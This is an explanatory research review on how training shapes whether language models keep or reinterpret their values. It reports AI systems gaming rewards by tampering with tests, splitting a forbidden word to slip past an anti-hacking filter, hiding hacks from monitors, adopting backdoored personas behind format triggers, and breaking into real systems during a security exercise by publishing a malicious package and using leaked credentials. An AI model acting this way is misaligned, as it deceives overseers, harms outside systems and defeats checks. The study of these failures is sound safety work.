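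The same control could help explain the motivated reasoning. The example answers in the second stage taught every character-trained model to consult its constitution while thinking. If the model without the harm rule also argued that its rules allowed the harmful answers, the habit of consulting rules would be the more likely source. If it gave those answers without such an argument, the harm rule would matter more. A version trained on the same answers with the reasoning removed would test the habit more directly.

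Khursheed and colleagues also tried scoring answers to the other prompts in each training step against the constitution, while still rewarding harmful answers in the special format. This slowed the change again, but by 120 steps the character-trained models still gave harmful answers to 65% of the requests. It is not surprising that the exception survived, since rewarding a model for following a rule in most situations and breaking it in one encourages it to keep the rule and learn an exception.

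### Reminders and reasons for the rules

If a model had forgotten its rules, a reminder might restore its old behaviour. Khursheed and colleagues tried two kinds of reminder after 60 training steps with the opposing reward. In the first, they put the full constitution in the model's instructions. In the second, they wrote the opening sentence of the model's reasoning, about checking the request against the constitution, and let the model continue. As a control for the second method, they used an opening sentence about restating the problem.

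Putting the constitution in the instructions modestly reduced harmful answers in all 12 trained models, and an opening sentence about the constitution did so in 11 of 12. In 3,458 comparisons with a control opening sentence, the model refused after the constitution sentence but answered after the control 524 times, and did the reverse 153 times. Refusals rose by a net 11 percentage points or so, and most of the harmful behaviour remained.

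One would expect this if the models had kept the rule but changed its meaning. A model that has learned to apply "serious harm" only to physical violence can recite the rule in full and still help with fraud. Reminding the gambling model to be careful would do little once it treats the coin flip as the careful choice. A reminder might work better if it stated how the rule applies to the case, for instance that a bet with a 50% chance of paying nothing isn't cautious, but these experiments tested only general reminders.

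Changing the motivation for the rules made little difference either. One constitution gave the rules without any justification. A second stated that the rules were binding because the constitution assigned them, and that arguments for an exception, however compelling, were "addressed to the wrong party". A third based the rules on loyalty to America, stating that the model should avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American systems. After the opposing reward, all three models were about equally harmful and argued for exceptions to the harm rule about equally often, including the model whose constitution rejected such arguments.

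This may not contradict the better result that Li, Wichers and colleagues got from model spec midtraining, because their models faced no such reward. An explanation might make a model less likely to produce an excuse but still not prevent a reward from reinforcing the excuses it does produce.

The particular explanation could matter too. National loyalty is an indirect reason not to help with a crime, because the model can accept it and still decide that one stolen credit card won't damage America's reputation. A reason about the victim would be harder to set aside. Khursheed and colleagues trained only one model for each constitution, and every model was a version of gpt-oss-20b, so their result gives reason to doubt that motivations help much under an opposing reward but doesn't prove that none would.

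### Cheating with and without an excuse

Models sometimes break a rule without first reinterpreting it. The evidence comes from reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without properly doing the task, for example by changing the tests that check its code.

In their second experiment, Khursheed and colleagues trained models on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. After this training, the original model cheated on 38% of a set of impossible programming problems, up from 3%. The two character-trained models also learned to cheat, at rates of 52% and 13%, even though their constitution forbade gaming an evaluation. Repeated runs varied so much that the difference between those two rates may mean little.

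The researchers then mixed in ordinary questions, including some about gaming a metric, and rewarded answers that followed the constitution. This did not reduce cheating on the programming problems. But on short written tasks, such as a thank-you note scored by how often it contains words like "grateful", the character-trained models cheated only about half as often as the original model, even after the coding rewards. The behaviour looks compartmentalised, with the rule still affecting how the models write notes but doing little to stop them from tampering with code.

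Colognese and Ward (2026) studied the excuses more directly in *Character training can mitigate reward hacking, but can also make it harder to detect*. According to Khursheed and colleagues' summary, Colognese and Ward gave models characters that favoured cheating, opposed it or were neutral, then rewarded all of them for reward hacking. The anti-cheating models that still learned to hack showed more motivated reasoning and left more of their hacks unmentioned in their reasoning.

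The first of these results agrees with what Khursheed and colleagues found for harmful requests. Two separate groups, using different kinds of character training, found that teaching a model to oppose a behaviour makes it more likely to argue for an exception once a reward has taught it that behaviour. The second result shows that the old value can also lead a model to leave the behaviour unmentioned. A model that has learned to disapprove of cheating may be less likely to write about cheating at all. Such omissions would lower the retained-reason rate, even if the old value caused them.

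Models without such character training may admit what they are doing. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov rewarded two larger models, GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5, for solving a wide range of hackable coding tasks. GPT-OSS would typically consider how to solve the problem, write something like "let's cheat", and then reason at length about how to do it. Sometimes it tried an honest solution first and failed. They never saw Kimi announce that it was about to cheat, although some of its hacks took several deliberate steps. In one, it split a forbidden word in two to get past an anti-hacking filter.

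"Let's cheat" cites no value in support of the choice, so it is neither a contradiction nor a reinterpretation as defined here. It is closer to giving no reason, although the word "cheat" may show that the model classes the act as improper. Kimi's lack of comment is harder to interpret, because it may have been using no rule or may have disregarded one without writing about it. Kimi was also harder to train, started with a lower tendency to hack, and most often hacked by writing in the expected outputs, which takes less planning. The same kind of reward can therefore lead to very different written reasoning, but this comparison doesn't show which feature of the models is responsible.

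Yudelson and Ivanov then tried something close to Howe and Carroll's experiment in reverse. Partway through training, they added to the prompt a forceful warning that reward hacking was unacceptable, but kept rewarding it. Hacking dropped briefly, then returned. In the transcripts they read, the models never mentioned the warning.

The prompts probably explain much of the difference from Howe and Carroll's results. Howe and Carroll told their models to work through each principle, so a model had to address a principle in writing before breaking it. Yudelson and Ivanov's models could earn the reward without discussing the warning. The timing also differed, because the warning was present while Yudelson and Ivanov's models were being rewarded for ignoring it, and these models had already learned to hack. If this explanation is right, a reward leads a model to reinterpret a rule mainly when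 something else, such as the prompt or earlier training, makes the model consider that rule.

Yudelson and Ivanov also found no signal on an evaluation that asks about the ethics of reward hacking, and they saw little sign of broader misalignment elsewhere. The models' general opinions may have stayed the same while their behaviour on coding tasks changed, as in the reversal experiments by Xu and colleagues, though "let's cheat" is hardly an attempt to reconcile those opinions with that behaviour.

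All of this makes a model's reasoning a less dependable source of evidence for people and automated monitors trying to catch violations.

### Real targets that models treated as part of an exercise

Something similar has happened outside experiments on opposing rewards. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional network. It was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

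The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5. It planned to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that most Python software is installed from, and wait for its target to install it. Early on, it noticed signs that it had reached the real internet. It reasoned that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be an attack on real systems and not okay, but then decided it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. It later published the package, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database.

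In this reasoning, the model keeps the ordinary meaning of the rule against attacking real systems but changes its account of the facts so that the rule no longer covers the action it chooses. Khursheed and colleagues' models instead accepted that the credit card was stolen and narrowed the meaning of harm. In both cases, the model can keep endorsing the rule while acting against it.

Anthropic tested whether the model could have interpreted the evidence better. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of each action in isolation and asked whether they came from a real or a simulated system. The copies classified 79% of the results as real. During the incident, the model had clearly identified the results as real in only about 1% of its actions. It described them as part of a simulation 72% of the time and didn't address whether they were real the rest of the time.

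The model's stated belief that it was in a simulation also influenced its actions less than one would expect. Anthropic returned to the moment just before the model committed to its plan, added evidence that the internet was real, and let the model continue. The share of runs in which it acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went outside the exercise in about 45% of runs with or without the new evidence. If it had been acting only because it believed in the simulation, weakening that belief should have made it go outside the exercise less often.

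The rule still had some effect, however. When Anthropic inserted a line stating that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. A reminder to stay within the systems named in the task stopped it 90% of the time when it came right before the model's next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent actions created a kind of momentum. The obstacle was different for Khursheed and colleagues' reminders, because training had rewarded the violation itself.

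The other models made different mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. An internal research model spent a long time testing its surroundings and concluded that it was on a replica of the entire internet. It stopped attacking when it realised this was false, but usually carried on when Anthropic reran that moment.

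In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models regularly wrote that they were in a simulation. In September, it wrote that it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about what Claude believed from what Claude said it believed. It now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness, though it found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

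Khursheed and colleagues suggest that rewards working against a model's values could be one factor in incidents like these, but the evidence doesn't establish that. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking in training explains why some models are more willing to break out of restricted environments, but it could not find a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. It found biased reasoning in transcripts from RL training, where the rate did not rise as training went on, unlike in Howe and Carroll's experiment. Adding more alignment training to RL reduced biased reasoning on a separate test, so training can affect it, though this doesn't show what originally caused it.

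## Triggers and formats that separate new behaviour from old values

If a model trained to gamble picks the gamble from lettered options but still recommends the sure $50 in ordinary chat, it has learned its new behaviour for only one kind of prompt. A researcher who tested it only in chat would conclude that training had failed, and one who used only lettered options would conclude that the model was no longer cautious.

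### What mixed data teach

Suppose the gambler's developer trains it on 1,000 money questions. In 200 of them, the options have letters and the answer is B. The other 800 are ordinary chats in which the assistant recommends the safe choice. A model that ignores the format can do no better than gamble 20% of the time on every question. Its average loss on that decision (the penalty that training tries to reduce) is then:

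−0.2 log₂ 0.2 − 0.8 log₂ 0.8 ≈ 0.72 bits

If the model gambles only when it sees lettered options, the loss falls almost to zero, so training favours attention to the format. If all 1,000 examples had lettered options and the answer B, a model that gambled everywhere would also reach zero loss, and the data would not favour treating chat differently. Khursheed and colleagues created a similar contrast with rewards that favoured harmful answers in only one request format.

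In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) ran several experiments of this kind on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples becomes harmful in many other situations. In the usual test, the model answers eight open questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", and a second model judges the answers.

For one experiment, they generated recipes for 3,000 dishes with fish or seafood and 3,000 without. Every fish recipe contained something dangerous (one for baked cod included crushed oleander leaves), and the others were safe. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixes in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were poisonous. They then asked the models each of the eight questions in its ordinary form and in a version about fish or the sea.

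With 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. It gave them 4.3% of the time when the user wanted to make money quickly in the maritime industry, 8.7% when the user was bored on a fishing trip, and 1.4% when the user asked about inviting historical figures to a seafood dinner. These rates are low, but no user asked for a recipe, so the model had learned something broader than "put poison in fish dishes" and had linked it to the sea.

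The split was less clear in GPT-4.1. The paper's appendix shows that the model gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions even with 10% poisonous recipes, although the main text reports none at any mix. As the share grew, the harmful behaviour appeared more often without any mention of fish.

### Insecure code and the format of the answer

Dubiński and colleagues got much higher rates when the harmful and harmless data looked nothing alike. They mixed ordinary helpful chat with examples in which the assistant responds to a request for code with insecure code and no warning. To bring back the coding context at test time, they added a system prompt telling the model to fill in a template and give its answer as a Python string. The questions stayed the same and had nothing to do with programming.

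| Model | Insecure code in the data | Misaligned, ordinary prompt | Misaligned, code-like format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Even when only one training example in ten was ordinary chat and the rest were insecure code, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. In earlier work, GPT-4o trained on insecure code alone gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on ordinary questions and 65% of the time with coding cues. Those tests used other prompts, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but mixing in ordinary chat seems to have reduced misalignment far more on ordinary questions than on those with coding cues.

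Misalignment rates differ widely between questions, which the averages don't show. When a user offered to grant the model one wish, a GPT-4o model trained on a larger share of insecure code could give fewer misaligned answers than one trained on a smaller share. To check this, Dubiński and colleagues trained six copies at each of three shares. The confidence intervals for the highest and lowest rates did not overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but they have no other. A researcher who tested only that question could easily conclude that extra bad data makes a model safer.

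Other coding cues worked too. Putting the question inside a web-application template usually had a strong effect, and a note that the user was a professional Python programmer had a weaker one. For DeepSeek-V3.1, fine-tuned on a mix that included bad security advice, the trigger was a request to explain things as if to a complete beginner. Someone who didn't know the training data would be unlikely to suspect such an ordinary phrase.

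Benign examples also help when they come after the harmful ones. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful chats. Its rate of misaligned answers fell almost to zero on ordinary prompts and to 0.41% with the code-like format, where nearly all the misaligned answers came from two of the eight questions. The original model gave no misaligned answers, so some of the behaviour survived, but far less than the 22.3% in the mixed experiment.

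### A persona behind a format

A trigger can work even when very few training examples contain it. Dubiński and colleagues describe a dataset that Betley, Cocola and colleagues created for *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025). It has 90 questions whose answers match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner as a favourite composer. Each of these questions includes the trigger, an instruction to put the answer between a start tag and an end tag. The other 3,000 examples are ordinary instructions and maths problems, with answers written by the model.

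After this training, GPT-4.1 normally identified itself as ChatGPT and behaved well. When the prompt asked for the tags, it gave its name as Hitler in 31% of replies, and 11% of its answers to the eight standard questions were misaligned. The specially formatted examples made up less than 3% of the data. An answer like "Wagner" is harmless by itself, but the model had apparently connected all 90 answers to Hitler, and it adopted his identity mainly when the prompt asked for the tags.

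Of the trigger experiments, this one comes closest to measuring both what a model says about itself and what it does. But the model gave a name rather than reasons for its choices, and its name and its misaligned answers were tested in separate replies. The results don't show whether the model thought of itself as Hitler, ChatGPT or anyone else when it gave a misaligned answer.

The 3,000 ordinary examples may not have been necessary for a split like this. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned three models on bad medical advice alone, with a similar instruction about tags in every request. The models gave misaligned answers 12.2% to 22.8% of the time when the test prompt included that instruction, and 0.0% to 1.0% of the time without it. When Saxena left the instruction out of training, models trained on the same advice gave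 misaligned answers to ordinary questions 9.5% to 23.5% of the time. Adding good medical advice to the data made little difference to the split.

Saxena concludes that mixing plays no role in creating the boundary, which seems right for these data. The models may have behaved well without the tags because they already did so before training, and training never showed them an untagged prompt that called for anything else. But training on insecure code alone still affected GPT-4o's answers to ordinary questions, even though every example contained a coding request. It may be easier to attach a behaviour to an identical, conspicuous instruction than to a general topic like programming. If so, mixing matters most when the harmful examples have no such instruction.

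The split was also weaker when Saxena used risky financial advice for training, with 6.3% to 16.3% of answers misaligned even without the tags. Saxena suggests that ideas about money and risk are harder to contain because they are spread through a model's general knowledge. A simpler explanation may be that one of the standard questions asks how to make a quick buck, which brings up the training topic even without the tags. That question alone could add up to 12.5 percentage points to the average. The rates for each question would show which explanation is right.

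The same problem could affect the gambler, since every test of its caution will involve money or risk. Its new behaviour will probably appear outside the lettered format more than bad medical advice appeared outside the tags.

### Contrast in the wrong place

A model fine-tuned on mixed data learns only the distinctions that the data contain. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on behaviour that was appropriate in its own setting. One dataset of about 1,000 examples covered choosing farm animals by sex, as breeders do. After training on it, the models gave misaligned answers to between 29.2% and 51.1% of questions about the equal treatment of men and women, up from between 0.6% and 3.4%. Another dataset contained recommendations to keep and share research data. Training on it raised the rate of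 misaligned answers to questions about users' private data from at most 2.4% to between 11.9% and 31.2%.

The researchers wrote the test questions to resemble the training examples. Rewording the questions reduced the effect but didn't remove it, so shared vocabulary was only part of the cause.

Adding good answers to privacy questions reliably protected the models' privacy advice, but adding up to 4,000 general safety examples did not. An example of an assistant refusing to help with a weapon contains no information about how a laboratory's measurements differ from an app's customer records.

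The gambler's developer could make the same mistake. If the 800 ordinary chats were about cooking and travel instead of money, two rules would fit the data equally well: gamble when the options are labelled with letters, or gamble when the subject is money. A model that learned the second rule would also give reckless financial advice in chat. The developer would need to include cautious chats about money in the mix to preserve the old caution in chat.

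### Requests that excuse the behaviour

Sometimes the training prompt includes an innocent reason for the bad behaviour. In one version of the insecure-code data, users say they need vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a course on secure programming. The assistant's answers are the same as in the original data, but writing them is now helpful. In earlier work, models trained on this version showed no broad misalignment.

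Dubiński and colleagues repeated the test with the eight questions presented as material for a class. GPT-4.1's misaligned answers rose from almost zero to 7.1%, while a version trained on secure code stayed near zero. GPT-4o reached only 0.3%, so the effect depends heavily on the model. The test prompt stated that the answer would not intentionally contain errors, but GPT-4.1 still seems to have responded to the classroom setting. The good reason given in its training prompts had become part of the trigger.

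Claude had written the code in those examples. When Dubiński and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write the insecure code itself and then trained it on its own answers, the rate with the classroom wording fell from 8.0% to zero. A second way of producing the answers gave almost the same result. Another model's text probably differs from what GPT-4.1 would have written, so training has to change GPT-4.1 more, and the model can easily learn to link that change to the wording of the request.

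Self-generated data did not help every model. In another experiment, a system prompt told the models to answer trivia questions wrongly and handle everything else normally. Dubiński and colleagues trained the models on wrong answers given under this prompt, then asked the eight standard questions with the prompt still in place. These are the rates of misaligned answers:

| Model | Trained on another model's answers | Trained on its own answers |
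|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21.6% | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 16.1% | 15.1% |

In both columns, the researchers discarded many answers for arbitrary reasons, such as containing a word that began with a particular letter. Without this filter, a model would have had almost nothing to learn from its own text, but the filter also meant that "its own answers" were not quite what the model would normally write. The researchers instead sorted answers from five models into five groups by the probability Qwen3-32B assigned them. Qwen's rate of misaligned answers rose from 2.7% after training on the most probable group to 15.8% after training on the fourth. Familiar data therefore did help Qwen, though using its own filtered answers had not.

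Including reasoning in the data also reduced misalignment. After training on Qwen's wrong trivia answers, DeepSeek gave misaligned answers 3.1% of the time when the data included the reasoning before each answer, and 6.3% when it didn't. Dubiński and colleagues also compare these figures with the 18.4% in the table, but that comparison is less fair because the training answers differed in length, which may have mattered. They were at most eight words long in the data behind the 18.4% and at least twenty in the later data.

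The researchers think the reasoning works by giving an innocent explanation, such as that the user wants a wrong answer. If they are right, a model trained to gamble might more easily stay cautious elsewhere if each example explained why the user wanted a gamble. But they turned off the model's reasoning during the test, so we don't know whether it would have repeated that explanation.

### Which prompts act as triggers

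A trigger doesn't have to look like the prompts in the training data. The clearest evidence comes from inoculation prompts, which openly request the bad behaviour during training. Developers then remove them in the hope that the behaviour will disappear too. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), every insecure-code example came with a system prompt that called the model a malicious, evil assistant. The trained models behaved well without that prompt, but they became misaligned again when told they were evil, and to some degree when told "You write secure code".

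Dubiński and colleagues found triggers that were even harder to predict. They retrained the persona model with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". With that instruction, the model called itself Hitler almost every time, and it often did so even when told never to adopt unexpected characters. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", some copies never called themselves Hitler and others did so 90% of the time, although the copies differed only in the random seed used in training. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes similar variation with an invented word as the cue, and a negated version of the training prompt often still triggered the behaviour.

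The model's internal activations predict triggers better than the wording of the prompts does. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, trained two Qwen models on five kinds of bad advice with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. They then tried many other system prompts and recorded the activations just before each reply. The closer these were to the average activations for the training examples, the more often the model gave misaligned answers, with rank correlations of 0.89 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. For text similarity between the prompts, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.51.

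In a second task, the models were trained to write in capital letters. Textual similarity was useless as a predictor, while activations still gave correlations of about 0.9. These correlations don't establish that the similar activations cause the behaviour, but they suggest that researchers could search for triggers with little compute by comparing activations before generating any replies. This requires access to the model's weights and the suspect training examples.

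"Lettered options" may therefore be too narrow a description of what triggers the gambler's new behaviour. A numbered list, a quiz or an instruction not to answer with a letter might also trigger it.

### Splits that nobody intended

The experiments above used deliberate contrasts, but ordinary development can create them too. Dubiński and colleagues summarise a case from *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025), in which models learned to reward hack and became more broadly misaligned. Safety training on chat-like prompts then removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agentic tests, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task over many steps.

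This is plausibly because the safety examples showed the models how to behave in conversations and included little that resembled an agent's work. Such a model could explain well why cheating is wrong whenever a person asked, but still cheat when left alone with a coding task, so one couldn't predict its conduct as an agent from its explanations.

The wording or layout of a single dataset can cause smaller accidents. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) traced several of them in Tülu 3, a model whose developers published its training data. In about 250 of the training examples, the prompt asks "When did X invent Y?" about something X didn't invent, such as James Watt and the airplane, and the response corrects the false premise. The trained model also denied true premises in questions of this form, including that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. When Murray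 and colleagues retrained the model, removing the corrections or adding examples with true premises reduced the false denials, so the data caused them.

Another cue was LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas. It appeared in 23% of the prompts in one of Tülu's maths datasets and in 0.07% of those in the others. Most answers in the first dataset called a Python algebra library that the finished model can't run. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to new questions without changing their meaning, the model called the library 50% more often and invented the results, so its accuracy fell. Later RL on maths problems did not remove this behaviour.

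Tülu had learned to give short yes-or-no answers from data-extraction tasks with labels such as "Context:". When researchers rewrote logic problems in that style, without asking for short answers, the model used 70% fewer tokens and often replied with a single word. Its accuracy dropped by 14%. If a researcher tested the gambler in a similar layout, the layout would cause it to leave out many of its reasons, whether or not its caution had changed.

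In the other finding, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked "Is 5+8=13?" and replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. The fact it cited supports the answer it had just rejected. Haiku made this mistake in all twenty trials of "Is 2+5=7?" and in none of "Isn't 2+5=7?" A surface feature of the prompt can thus cause a mismatch between a reason and an answer, even when no old value is involved. Claude's training data are not public, so Murray and colleagues could not trace the cause as they had for Tülu.

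These studies covered only single questions and answers. In Tülu, putting earlier exchanges before the question made false denials less common, even when those exchanges contained more denials. Claude's published system prompts also suppressed many of the failures. A trigger that is strong in a bare test prompt may therefore be weaker in a long conversation or a finished product.

### Measuring reasons on both sides of a trigger

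These studies mostly score models' answers and actions, and rarely record how a model justifies a changed choice. They therefore give direct evidence that behaviour is compartmentalised, but only indirect evidence about whether a model keeps its old reasons. For example, a model trained on poisonous fish recipes might suggest something dangerous for a fishing trip and justify it by citing the user's safety or boredom, or give no reason.

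Two studies compared misaligned models' behaviour with their self-descriptions, though neither used triggers. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data. They showed each model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI and asked which it resembled. Models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice chose the misaligned AI in at least 96% of trials, while those trained on insecure code, bad legal advice or bad security advice always chose the aligned AI. Yet all six often behaved badly. When the researchers kept only the worst of ten replies to each question, 65% of the insecure-code model's replies were harmful, as were 97% of the security-advice model's.

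When shown one of its own replies beside an invented alternative, the insecure-code model also picked its own as the one it had written 97% of the time if the reply was fairly harmless, but only 14% of the time if it was very harmful.

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) seem to have found the opposite in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*. Their GPT-4.1 models rated themselves as more misaligned after harmful training and less so after corrective training. But the ratings in the two studies are similar. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models trained on insecure code rated themselves at 0.36 on average, compared with 0.04 for the originals. Weckauff and colleagues' three models that called themselves aligned scored 0.28 to 0.41 on a similar scale, also up from 0.04. A model whose self-rating has moved only partway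 towards misaligned will still pick "aligned" when given only two options. A study of retained reasons should therefore avoid asking a model only whether it is cautious or bold.

Neither study asked the models why they had made a particular choice. A researcher could do so by training the gambler on the mix described earlier, with 200 lettered gambles and 800 cautious chats about money, and asking it 100 new questions in both formats before and after training. A control model would train on the same number of gambles, split evenly between the two formats so that the letters no longer predicted the answer. The model should choose and then explain its choice in the same reply, and the researcher would calculate a retained-reason rate for each format. If training changed 80 choices in the lettered format and only four in chat, the chat rate would be based on too few choices to mean much, but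 those four would show how far the new behaviour had spread to chat.

Asking for an explanation can remove the trigger. The lettered examples contain no explanations, so "Why did you pick that?" looks much more like the chats. The model might choose B because of the lettered format, then explain the choice as it would in chat, where it still talks about caution. In that case, it would cite its old value because the format changed.

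To check for this, the researcher could leave the fine-tuned model's answer, B, in the conversation and ask for the reason in two separate runs, once inside the lettered template and once as an ordinary message. If the model cited caution for 20 of the 80 changed choices in the template and 60 in chat, the retained-reason rates would be 25% and 75% for the same choices. The original model, with B filled in as its answer, would also have to answer both versions, because any model might mention caution more often in chat.

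The researcher would also need to train several copies, because the persona models varied so much with the random seed, and to test near variants of the trigger, such as numbered options and quizzes. If the models also gamble on those variants but still give cautious explanations, then more formats trigger the new choice than trigger the new reasons, which a single test format could not reveal.

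## How the amount and order of training affect what survives

The gambler's developer may think the model still talks about caution because it had too little training, and expect a longer run to remove that talk. A longer run can mean several things, and most experiments vary only one of them.

### Four meanings of more training

Suppose the developer starts with 500 money questions, each followed by the letter B. The developer could write 1,500 more examples or make four passes through the original 500. The model sees 2,000 answers either way, but repetition adds no new situations, and varied situations seemed to help Xu and colleagues' models generalize. The developer could also raise the learning rate, so that each training step changes the weights more. Or the developer could keep the gambling data the same and then train the model on something else, such as customer service.

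Extra passes through the same training documents can add very little. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues (2025) trained models for three passes on invented documents about how often Claude cheats for reward. Most of the change in cheating came in the first 64 steps, which covered about 59 million tokens, less than one pass through either of their two sets of documents.

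Extra RL steps can add even less. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) rewarded Llama 3.3 70B for cheating on coding problems. Once the model cheated nearly every time, its GRPO updates shrank almost to nothing, and its broader misbehaviour stayed level until the end of the run. Howe and Carroll's models usually reached the maximum reward within ten rounds, so an eleventh round might not have added much motivated reasoning either.

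The size of the internal change is also a poor guide to what happens to a model's values. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Jerry Kaplan fine-tuned a model on correct medical advice and measured its activations along a direction associated with power-seeking. This harmless training shifted the measurement about twice as much as the additional shift from harmful advice, but it didn't make the model's choices more self-interested. Bozoukov and colleagues, however, changed both a model's choices and its self-description with just one rank-1 adapter. Kaplan cites work by Gulati and Raval in which misalignment grew steadily with adapter size, but adapter size doesn't measure how large the internal change is.

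### Raising the share of harmful advice

Kaplan's main experiment trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small reasoning model, with two passes over 6,000 medical questions. It varied the share of answers that were subtly harmful, from none to all, while keeping the number of examples, the number of passes and the adapter settings fixed.

Kaplan then tested whether the models would turn down resources or access they didn't need, using 30 questions in six wordings each, and requested medical advice with another 240 questions. The table shows how many percentage points the share of unselfish answers fell, compared with a model trained only on correct advice, and how often the medical advice was harmful.

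| Harmful share of training | Fall in unselfish answers, reasoning on | Fall, reasoning off | Harmful medical advice, reasoning on | Harmful advice, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 | 2% | 42% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 | 4% | 51% |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 | 7% | 54% |

Qwen appears to have a threshold somewhere between 75% and 90% when tested only with reasoning on, but the same weights show a fairly steady slope with reasoning off. Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning phase, behaved more like Qwen with reasoning off.

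Even the threshold is less certain than it appears in the table. When the model ran out of tokens before answering, Kaplan discarded the attempt and asked again, which may have removed some of the worst replies. In a later run, Kaplan cut the reasoning off at 4,096 tokens and kept every reply, and the model trained on 75% harmful advice showed a detectable fall of 4.4 points. Kaplan also trained only one model at each of 90%, 95% and 99%.

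The design can't show how many harmful examples it takes to change a model. The total stayed at 6,000 answers, so adding harmful ones meant removing correct ones. At 75% harmful, the data contained 4,500 harmful answers and 1,500 correct ones. The shift at 90% could come from having more harmful answers or fewer correct ones. The threshold might be a different percentage in a set of 60,000 questions.

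Kaplan did not ask the models to describe their values, because the same altered weights would produce the description. The nearest comparison is between a model's hypothetical choices about extra resources and the medical advice it gives. With reasoning off and a harmful share of 75%, the choices had covered 71% of their full shift and the advice 78%. This is some evidence that the two change together, but neither includes a reason.

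The experiment gives a rough count of how often the model's reasoning no longer fit its choice. Kaplan used the same automatic classifier on the end of the model's reasoning and on its answer to the resource questions. After the model was trained only on harmful advice, about 52 of 335 answers were not aligned, and 22 of those (about 42%) followed reasoning that still looked aligned. These replies resemble contradictions, where the model argues for declining the resource and then takes it.

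The percentage of bad answers that followed aligned reasoning doesn't clearly depend on the amount of harmful data. The model trained on correct advice gave about 12 bad answers, 6 of them after aligned reasoning, and the model trained on 75% harmful advice gave about 17, 5 of them after aligned reasoning. More harmful data produced more bad answers, but these counts are too small to show whether it lowered the percentage. The classifier is also less reliable here, because Kaplan had checked it only on answers, and it counted a hedged reply as misaligned.

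The difference between reasoning on and off may come from the training data, which contained questions and answers but no reasoning. Fine-tuning may have changed mainly how the model answers directly. If so, the old behaviour continues during reasoning because training didn't cover that phase, as with the formats in the previous section. Allowing 256 tokens of the model's own reasoning reduced the fall at 75% harmful data from about 21 points to 5. Filling the same space with dots also seemed to reduce the fall, though less reliably, so what the model wrote probably explains only part of the reduction.

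A model trained to gamble on answers that contain only the option letter could behave the same way. It might pick the gamble, B, when it answers at once and the safe $50 when it reasons first. Changing the choice it makes after reasoning might take much more data than changing its immediate answer.

### Models that comply and then regret it

Some developers train models to comply with every request, however harmful, so they can measure dangerous abilities without refusals getting in the way. Researchers call these models helpful-only. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* (Khursheed, Sosis and Roger, 2026) examines several of them, including helpful-only versions of Claude and a version of Qwen3-32B called Jinx.

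The old value remained in some of the models. The helpful-only Claude Sonnet 4.5 still often refused harmful requests. Both it and Jinx also frequently expressed regret when a user asked about a harmful answer they had just given, and called the answer inappropriate. The regret came in a later message, so a researcher who searched only the compliant answers for warnings would miss it.

Nobody outside the companies knows how much training most of these models received, so the researchers also trained Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models themselves to comply with harmful requests. They used supervised examples and then RL, with maths problems mixed in to preserve general ability. These models also very often expressed regret when asked. The retrained Haiku described refusing harmful requests as part of its own values, although its training had rewarded it for complying. But this is the model's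 general account of itself, not the reason it gives while complying.

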